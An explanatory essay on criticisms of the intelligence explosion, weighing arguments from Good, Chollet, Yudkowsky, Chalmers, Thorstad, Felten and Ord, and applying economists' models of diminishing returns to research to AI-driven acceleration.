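# Criticisms of the intelligence explosion: is it plausible, could it come within 150 years, and how much would it change?

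## What is an intelligence explosion, and which three claims do critics dispute?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, those systems do the research even better, and progress speeds up so much that years of advances happen within months or less. Many writers call this the singularity, a term that goes back to a 1958 text by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled talking with John von Neumann about ever faster technological change. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, quotes the passage. For decades the idea appeared mostly in philosophy, science fiction and online forums. Economists and AI companies now study it too, because AI systems have begun to do a significant share of AI research.

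Recursive self-improvement is a weaker idea than an intelligence explosion. It means that AI systems help make better AI systems, whether or not progress speeds up as a result. This already happens, and critics dispute only the explosion.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument in two sentences. It has four steps:

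1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good began his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes the AI systems that companies build today.

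If the machine exists, the next two steps follow almost by definition. The last step does not, and critics dispute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and answer that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process needs something that the machines cannot supply fast enough. In either case, each machine could still design a better one, but each design could take longer than the last.

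In another passage, reprinted on the quotation site organism.earth, Good wrongly thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the machine within the twentieth century, and expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way". His 1960s version of the idea therefore already included claims about what is possible, when it would happen and what the consequences would be.

### The three claims

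lukeprog (2011), in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, pulled these claims apart. The username belongs to Luke Muehlhauser, who had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and posted the page on the forum LessWrong on 22 November 2011. Muehlhauser set out to collect criticisms of the claims that an intelligence explosion is plausible, that it is likely within the next 150 years, and that it would have a massive impact on civilisation. Plausibility, timing and size are convenient short names for them. The 150 years run to late 2161.

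The page lists thirteen criticisms, each with a reply, but doesn't sort them by the claim they dispute. Some are easy to match to a claim. The philosopher J. R. Lucas disputed plausibility, arguing from Gödel's theorem that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. Another critic, Bell, disputed the timing, expecting humanity to destroy itself first. The physicist David Deutsch disputed how much AI would change, seeing no reason to treat it as a "mould-breaking technology" when billions of humans already exist. Muehlhauser replied that digital minds would have transformative advantages in speed, copying and coordination.

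Muehlhauser's other replies were thinner. To the objection that we would have seen an explosion by now if one were possible, he answered only "Not true." One reader called it "the kid version" of the page, and another urged him to write the most convincing attack he could before thinking about answers. Still, the division into three claims was useful because it let one commenter accept the claims about plausibility and size but reject the one about timing. This commenter thought people would never let an explosion go ahead without intermediate stages, which would probably last more than 150 years.

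The best criticism on the page was also in the comments, where a reader called antigonus asked how hard it is for an intelligence of level *x* to build one of level *y*. Antigonus wrote this difficulty as *f(x, y)*, measured for instance in expected development time. Good's definition supports the claim that, for a fixed *y*, the difficulty falls as *x* rises, so smarter designers reach the same goal sooner. But an explosion needs *f(x, x+1)* to fall as *x* rises, so that each step up takes less time than the one before.

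A machine can be better than people at designing machines without progress speeding up. Suppose people take ten years to build a machine with an IQ of 180 and would need forty to build one with an IQ of 190. If the 180 machine builds the 190 machine in twenty years, it is twice as good a designer as the people who made it, but progress has slowed to half its former speed.

### How AI systems improve now

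Whether the steps get shorter depends on what goes into them. A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the system predicts pieces of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers refine the result. For mathematics and coding, they now do much of this by having the model attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. Running the finished model is called inference.

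Compute, one of the four inputs to this process, is the computing power that companies use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Researchers track improvements in algorithms, or methods, through algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, the compute needed to match that model's pretraining performance fell by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Researchers usually make the simple assumption that efficiency and compute multiply, so a company that triples its efficiency and quadruples its compute gets the equivalent of a training run with twelve times the compute.

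The remaining inputs are data (internet text, expert demonstrations, practice problems) and human researchers, who pick the ideas, write the code and run the experiments. Experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

AI can contribute at almost any of these points. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate hardware from software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI can help to design chips, but factories take years to build. In software, AI can write code, propose and test methods, and generate training data, and a company can put the improved system back to work on research almost at once. The paper therefore concentrates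 on an explosion that runs on software alone.

In their account, the loop begins when AI systems get better and cheaper to run. This increases a company's effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model also includes a slower route, in which more capable systems earn more revenue and the revenue buys more chips and data.

Feedback of this kind is not new, since better chips have long run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the research it takes over. Improving a tool that does a tenth of the research speeds up only that tenth, while improving one that does nearly all of it speeds up nearly everything. The possible obstacles they list are ideas that become harder to find, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as training runs of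 three months or more.

### Competing definitions

People who argue about the intelligence explosion often have different events in mind. Good did not say how fast it would happen, and said only that it would leave human intelligence "far behind". Walsh, a critic, imagined a machine that can redesign itself, and whose intelligence then grows exponentially and quickly exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

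In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad interprets the hypothesis as a similarly large claim, that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's future. He calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most writers therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held for ever is called singular growth.

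Such equations have failed before. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model in which the human population became infinite in 2026. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion much less strictly, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. Under this definition, nothing has to become infinite, and the acceleration can end.

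Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They call the milder possibility self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. Chan and colleagues note that a software-driven explosion, as they define it, requires self-sustaining acceleration, but self-sustaining acceleration need not produce an explosion. For example, if progress on fixed inputs ran 5% faster each year, it would be self-sustaining acceleration, but it would take a long time to become fast enough to call an explosion.

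Whether an objection succeeds depends on these differences. For example, Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, raises the objection from physical limits on Muehlhauser's page. He argues that computers that design faster computers will never lead to infinitely fast ones, because exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time.

Suppose that AI researchers double algorithmic efficiency in four months, and that each further doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to 16 months (4 + 3 + 2.25 + ...), so mathematically efficiency becomes infinite at that point. If efficiency instead hits a ceiling after ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, it never becomes infinite, and Hawkins has refuted an explosion in the sense of Cunningham and colleagues. But the last five doublings before the ceiling take about three months, compared with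 twenty at the opening pace, so there is still an explosion in the sense of Chan and colleagues.

Hawkins partly concedes this, allowing that such a computer "might accelerate the rate of improvements for a while". Chan and colleagues, in turn, agree that infinite progress is impossible and that returns to research must eventually fall. The remaining question is where the ceiling lies. If it came after two doublings, neither definition would be met. Muehlhauser replied that physical limits easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system, but the page includes no calculation for that, and Chan and colleagues call the distance to the limits uncertain.

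The same mismatch limits Thorstad's argument. He argues that nobody has justified the claim of *sustained* growth across many orders of magnitude, and he expressly sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. A reader could accept all of this and still expect three years of AI progress to happen in six months at some point in the 2030s. That would be enough to worry a government or a company, so Chan and colleagues' definition is more useful for most purposes.

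### What counts as evidence

Antigonus also distinguished criticisms that try to show an explosion is unlikely from those that only try to show the arguments for it are weak. If the second kind succeeds, readers return to whatever they believed beforehand. Thorstad's criticism is mainly of this kind, because he calls the growth claims extraordinary and puts the burden of proof on those who make them. This kind of criticism needs less evidence, but new data can more easily undermine it.

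On plausibility, theory can rule out particular versions of an intelligence explosion, as the limits argument does, but it rarely shows how large the relevant effects are. Economic models identify which effects to measure. The basic model of Cunningham and colleagues multiplies three of them: how strongly extra capability raises research effort, how strongly extra effort improves the algorithms, and how strongly better algorithms raise capability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates with no outside help, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product is now below 1 but rising. Their numbers are rough, largely because companies hold the good data. For example, they found no public data on what share of research budgets companies spend on running AI systems to do research.

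The evidence on timing is mostly surveys, forecasts and extrapolated trends. Many surveys ask about something slightly different from an intelligence explosion. Thorstad cites one by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which the median researcher put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2050. That forecast covers Good's starting point but not his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

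Economic data bear on the claim about size, where the gap between current AI and AI after an explosion is widest. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey is good evidence of how slowly firms have turned recent AI into output, but much weaker evidence about systems several generations ahead. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI could improve explosively at work that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics, while the rest of the economy changes at roughly its old pace.

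## Is intelligence the kind of thing that can be raised again and again?

Several critics reject the plausibility claim without using data. Some argue that a machine cannot be intelligent at all. Others argue that intelligence is not a quantity designers could keep raising, or that nobody can measure it well enough to say that it is rising. If one of these objections succeeded, Good's argument would fail before the loop began, and the economic estimates would hardly matter.

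### What machines cannot be

Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can fully model a mind. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic leaves some true formula unprovable. Lucas took a machine to be a formal system in physical form, so he concluded that for every machine there is a formula that it cannot prove but that people can see to be true. The philosopher John Searle objected on different grounds, arguing that running a program is never enough by itself to give a system thoughts that are about anything.

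The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, answered both. Lucas's reasoning covers only machines that work by formal rules, and an intelligence explosion does not require machines of that kind. If the brain relies on a quantum process that no ordinary computer can copy, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, engineers could build devices that use the same process. To maintain the objection, a critic has to deny that the brain is a physical mechanism. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for the much stronger claim about the brain.

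The logician Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument that people belong to a higher class of computing power than any digital computer. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers pointed out that one such class already includes mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Even if AI can never leave that class, there is no reason to think that people are near the top of it.

Chalmers responds to Searle by stipulating that "intelligence" means behaviour, which covers the outputs a system produces and those it would produce in other circumstances. That definition is enough for this purpose, because a system that finds a better training method will make the next system better whether or not it understands anything. Whether it understands may still matter a great deal for ethics.

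### Experience and surroundings

Jeff Hawkins, the Palm founder, argues that experience and training largely define intelligence. An intelligent machine would have to learn each field of expertise, which takes time and deliberate attention, so no machine could become extremely intelligent quickly. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, replied that intelligence, defined as the power to steer towards goals, does not necessarily need experience of the outside world. This reply looks much weaker now, because today's systems get most of their ability from huge amounts of data. He also replied that a machine spread across the internet could learn through billions of sub-agents and pass each lesson to all of them almost at once.

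This second reply is still a good one. A company can copy a trained network in seconds, so it has to train the network only once however many copies it runs, whereas a surgeon cannot pass thirty years of practice on to a student. Hawkins is right that each round of training takes time, but he has not shown that it takes too long for progress to speed up.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, made a broader case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky tested only whether Chollet's arguments rule out an explosion, and did not try to prove that one will happen.

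Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence is always specific to a situation. An octopus is good at being an octopus, he argued, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of the theorem, and Yudkowsky explained the error. "All possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns, where nothing can be learned from the past. Someone who thinks every sequence of coin flips is equally likely will see a thousand heads in a row and still put the chance of heads on the next flip at 50%. A better method is Laplace's rule, which gives the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M*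 + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a fixed guess of 73%, which suits only coins with that bias. A person is more general still, and would also notice if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails.

In a world with patterns, some methods work across far more problems than others. People have walked on the Moon, which is about as far from the environment they evolved in as an octopus's body is. Chollet's supporting evidence, that every AI system of 2017 was "hyper specialized", is also out of date, because a single language model now writes software, does mathematics and translates between languages.

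An intelligence explosion does not need a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers restates Good's argument using any ability, *G*, that helps its owner build systems with more of it, and any other ability, *H*, that people care about and that rises with *G*. For example, *G* could be programming and *H* could be scientific reasoning. Critics of this version can question whether *H* rises with *G*. Chalmers finds this link more plausible when *H* is the ability to do science than when it is the ability to be happy.

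Chollet also argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems long thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains differ very little compared with the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. By the same reasoning, one could have inferred that humans would never build rockets because the cleverest chimpanzees had failed to. The reply succeeds in showing that the human range sets no upper limit for machines, but it does not show how far beyond that range they could get.

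Chollet argues that intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". On this view, only a whole civilisation can build a human-level AI, and such an AI would be no more able than an individual human to build something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky answered with examples from games. People had played Go for centuries when the program AlphaGo Zero, starting with no record of human play, taught itself in three days to play far better than any person. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves in an online forum, so a crowd does not always outperform a single mind. But games are unusually favourable to Yudkowsky's case. Unlike most scientific work, Go has fully known rules and a clear result at the end of every game, so a computer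 can generate as much experience as it has time to compute.

A better answer to Chollet is that companies train the AI systems of 2026 on much of what civilisation has written, and then give them computers, code libraries and colleagues. His argument counts against a single isolated machine that becomes vastly more intelligent by rewriting itself, but it has little force against thousands of AI systems doing research inside a company, which is the case Chan and colleagues consider.

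Chollet's argument about bottlenecks still stands. He observed that systems which improve themselves are common: investors use their profits to make more profits, and manufacturers use robots to make better robots. Yet none explodes, because improving one part of a system soon makes another part the constraint. Chollet repeats the point in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, where he accepts that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" and denies only that it typically ends in an explosion. His main example is science. He estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and argues that progress stays linear partly because growing knowledge takes longer to learn and forces researchers into narrower fields.

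Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent record of science. He blamed human bureaucracies and thought a unified AI would escape their problems, but he gave no evidence for this. His main counterexample, world GDP, has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system can do so. But steady exponential growth is far from an explosion, as Thorstad's arithmetic on 2% annual growth shows.

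One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments supports both sides. Chollet had written that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster while they still had to wait for ordinary computers, and guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold. If Chollet were right, it would not speed up at all, which is hard to believe. But even Yudkowsky expected waiting for computers to cancel 95% of the thousandfold gain. He also guessed that computers a thousand times faster, with ordinary researchers, would speed up progress at most fivefold. These are guesses, but they make Chollet's objection a matter of how much progress could speed up, rather than a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible. At fifty times the speed, a year of progress would take about a week, compared with ten months at 1.2 times.

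### Hard problems and diminishing returns

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) tried to prove that improvement must stop. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, he argued that unless P = NP, there are no "extendible methods", Chalmers's term for ways of making AI that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent AI.

P and NP are classes of problems. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, for instance with its square or cube. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in such a time. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a given route through a list of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but nobody knows a method that can, for every possible list, quickly tell whether such a route exists. If P = NP, a fast method exists for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ,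 but the question was still open in December 2026.

McDermott's theorem can be true without counting against an intelligence explosion, because it sets a very high standard for an extendible method. Each round of improvement must yield a program that quickly solves every solvable problem of a certain size in one of the hardest families in NP, and the size must rise from round to round. No method can do this forever if P and NP differ. But an explosion requires only programs that improve until they far outperform people, who cannot solve every such problem quickly either. McDermott accepted this argument.

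The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives examples of how little such limits constrain practical work. Computers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Approximate answers are usually good enough, and typical cases are often much easier than the worst ones. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb, as long as they were better than ours.

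Complexity is a stronger objection when it causes diminishing returns. The writer Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure contradicts his own assumptions. If a team at level 1 has built an AI at level 2, the AI has twice the team's design ability, so it can handle a problem twice as hard and build a successor at level 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next two systems reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones approach a limit of 4.

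So Naam is right that progress would stall under this assumption, although well above the starting point. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would double with each new system indefinitely. Naam also assumes that computing power stays fixed.

Chalmers had already identified this as the weak point in Good's argument. The argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every round adds 10%, fifty rounds multiply intelligence by 117, but if the first round adds 10% and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument for the thesis and said that the success of his case might depend largely on it. Thorstad finds the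 existing arguments for it weak.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. A superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can do. AI design may differ in both respects, but defenders of the intelligence explosion have to show that it does.

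Chalmers disputes the view that the returns vanish just above the human level. Even if evolution had nearly exhausted the possible designs, which would be very surprising, machines could still be faster and more numerous than people. A system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us even without a better algorithm. Similarly, Hawkins's hard limits exist, but nothing suggests that they lie close to human ability.

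### The problem of measurement

Any claim about a 10% gain in intelligence assumes a scale on which 10% means something. In *Singularity Skepticism*, a series of posts from January 2018 for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued against an explosion using a familiar scale, the Elo ratings of chess players. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. For more than thirty years the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, even though computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially.

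Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, with intelligence rising at a speed proportional to its own *logarithm*. Intelligence at time *T* would then grow roughly as *T* × log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion. He claimed only that machine design plausibly works like this, and that Good was therefore wrong to write "unquestionably".

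CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains why they had a point. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten.

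Suppose, for illustration, that a chess program gains 50 points a year from a starting rating of 2,000, and plays the original version of itself every eight years:

| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating the original | Expected score against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

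All three columns describe the same games, but the ratings rise in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score levels off. If computing power grows by 60% a year, the rate Felten gives for Moore's law, it rises about 43-fold every eight years. Each 43-fold increase yields ten times the odds, which is equivalent to 400 rating points, but in the last eight years it adds less than one percentage point to the expected score. Returns diminish on all three measures, but how sharply depends on the measure.

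Felten's equation has the same problem. In his model, the yearly gain in intelligence slowly increases. If his scale works like Elo, equal yearly gains mean exponential growth in the odds of winning, so the path he called "barely more than linear" would also be super-exponential. The chess record doesn't show which description is better. Chalmers noted in 2010 that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an explosion works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. He therefore asked for measures that match our intuitions about intelligence, which is sensible but hard to apply to machines. Felten himself ended up close to this view. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* calls putting numbers on intelligence "fraught with complexity".

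Some facts do not depend on the scale. The program of year 16 beats the program of year 8 in every column, and the date on which each program appears stays the same. Ord adds that the scale does not affect whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. If a quantity reaches infinity in 18 months, so does its logarithm. If it grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, and neither reaches infinity at any finite date. Felten's model is not singular on either scale. Whether growth is faster than exponential does depend on the scale, so a chart of AI progress that curves upwards proves little until someone has justified its vertical axis.

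Even singular growth can be an illusion when the same progress can also be measured on a scale with a maximum. Ord's example is reliability. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right makes about one mistake in every 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right makes one in every 1,000. At 100%, the average run between mistakes is infinite, but the system has only got full marks on a limited set of tasks. Ord warns that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, works somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of work but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

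Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion largely avoids these difficulties because it compares lengths of time. If the chess program made its progress from year 8 to year 24 in six months instead, that would be 32 times faster than expected, whether the progress is measured as 800 points or as a hundredfold gain in the odds. The weakness of this definition is that someone has to estimate how long the same progress would otherwise have taken.

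Economists avoid the problem in another way, by measuring algorithmic efficiency instead of intelligence. A new method that reaches the same result with half the compute is twice as efficient, however intelligence is measured. Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But more labour of the same quality may not be enough for every task. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited compute.

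## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add researchers?

When a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next doubling. Critics expect they won't, because research in most fields has become steadily harder. Economists have a standard equation for comparing the two effects.

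### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad makes the fullest version of this criticism. He gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could keep growing at an accelerating rate:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Very few things grow so fast for so long, and it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Research is like fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are in the shallows and the remaining ones are warier and deeper down.
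3. A single bottleneck can slow everything. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a program's work and cannot speed up the rest, the program runs at most ten times faster.
4. Physical limits get in the way. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

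Thorstad claims that these reasons give an explosion a low starting probability, not that they make it impossible. He concludes that neither of the two best-known philosophical defences, by Chalmers and Bostrom, is strong enough to overcome that low probability.

Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. His evidence is that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Sceptics accept that returns can be high early in a field, but the thesis holds only if they stay high through many rounds of improvement. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many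 of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed had any design ability.

Bostrom models the rate of change of intelligence as optimisation power (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence). If effort is high while recalcitrance stays low, an explosion follows. Thorstad thinks Bostrom's reasons for expecting this are plausible stories that he reads too much into, restatements of the hope for an explosion, or mistakes about history. In one of the plausible stories, engineers simulate a human brain on a computer. They could then quickly simplify the simulation or add simulations of other people, so the first improvements might come fast. But that gives no reason to expect fast improvement all the way to superintelligence,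 and Bostrom concedes that returns may soon diminish.

These replies succeed because one story about Turing cannot support a law that has to hold over many orders of magnitude, and Bostrom's equation predicts an explosion only if we already assume that recalcitrance will stay low.

Thorstad's own arguments vary in strength. If a bottleneck limited AI progress to ten times its current pace, a year of progress would still take only about five weeks, which would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. The linear gains in chess depend on the choice of scale, a problem economists avoid by measuring algorithmic efficiency instead. Neither problem affects the argument that ideas get harder to find, and economists have decades of data on it.

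### How much harder research has become

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity, the amount of progress that a given amount of research yields. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. They found similar declines in research productivity in other industries, and the think tank EIG, in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, quotes their conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

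Thorstad adds figures for medicine and farming. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Thorstad argues that new ideas would get harder to find even for AI researchers who are better at research than people. He grants that they may cope better with the growing amount a researcher has to know, but he says the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, because fewer easy ones are left.

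New ideas do get harder to find, but AI could also increase the number of researchers. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold, largely because every new researcher had to grow up, go to university and be paid a salary. A company can add AI researchers every time its algorithms improve.

### When does progress speed up?

In 1995 Charles Jones, one of the four economists, published a model of innovation that weighs these effects against each other. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both apply it to AI. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, efficiency improves at the speed

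d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

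*g* = *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down whenever β is above 0. But suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency then doubles the labour, so *L* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes, again apart from a constant,

*g* = *A*^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1. This *r* is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and below 1 it slows down. Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds roughly to an *r* of at least 1. (Toby Ord's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions uses the letter *r* for a different exponent, so its values are not comparable.)

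The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21.5 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is only about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of output, so *r* was about 5. The field that critics cite most often would have passed the test easily if better chips had been able to supply all of their own researchers. This figure is slightly too high for research labour alone, because Bloom and colleagues also counted spending on equipment, and Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower when only labour grows. Even so, the 18-fold fall in research productivity shows that β is above 0, but not that it is larger than λ.

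### Two worked cases

Suppose AI takes over all research when efficiency is tripling every year, and λ is 0.6. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which alone would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.4, each doubling also makes ideas 1.3 times as hard to find, so progress speeds up. If β is 0.8, ideas become 1.7 times as hard to find, so progress slows down. The table shows the total gain in efficiency since AI took over in both cases, and for β = 0.6, where growth is constant.

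| Years since full automation | β = 0.4 (*r* = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (*r* = 1) | β = 0.8 (*r* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2 | 18-fold | 9-fold | 6-fold |
| 3 | 217-fold | 27-fold | 13-fold |
| 4 | 38,000-fold | 81-fold | 23-fold |

When *r* is 1.5, the pace of progress is ten times its starting value after about 4.1 years. By then efficiency has risen 100,000-fold, and ideas are 100 times harder to find, but the larger workforce contributes 1,000 times as much. When *r* is 0.75, the pace halves after about 4.6 years, and efficiency has still risen 32-fold by then. Progress only slows down in this case, although economists say it "fizzles out".

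An explosion would be hard to recognise early. In the first row, the explosive case is only about 30% ahead of the fizzling one after a year, and current measurements are too rough to tell the cases apart from one year's data. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of current efficiency growth that range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the largest scale, to tenfold a year for all methods together.

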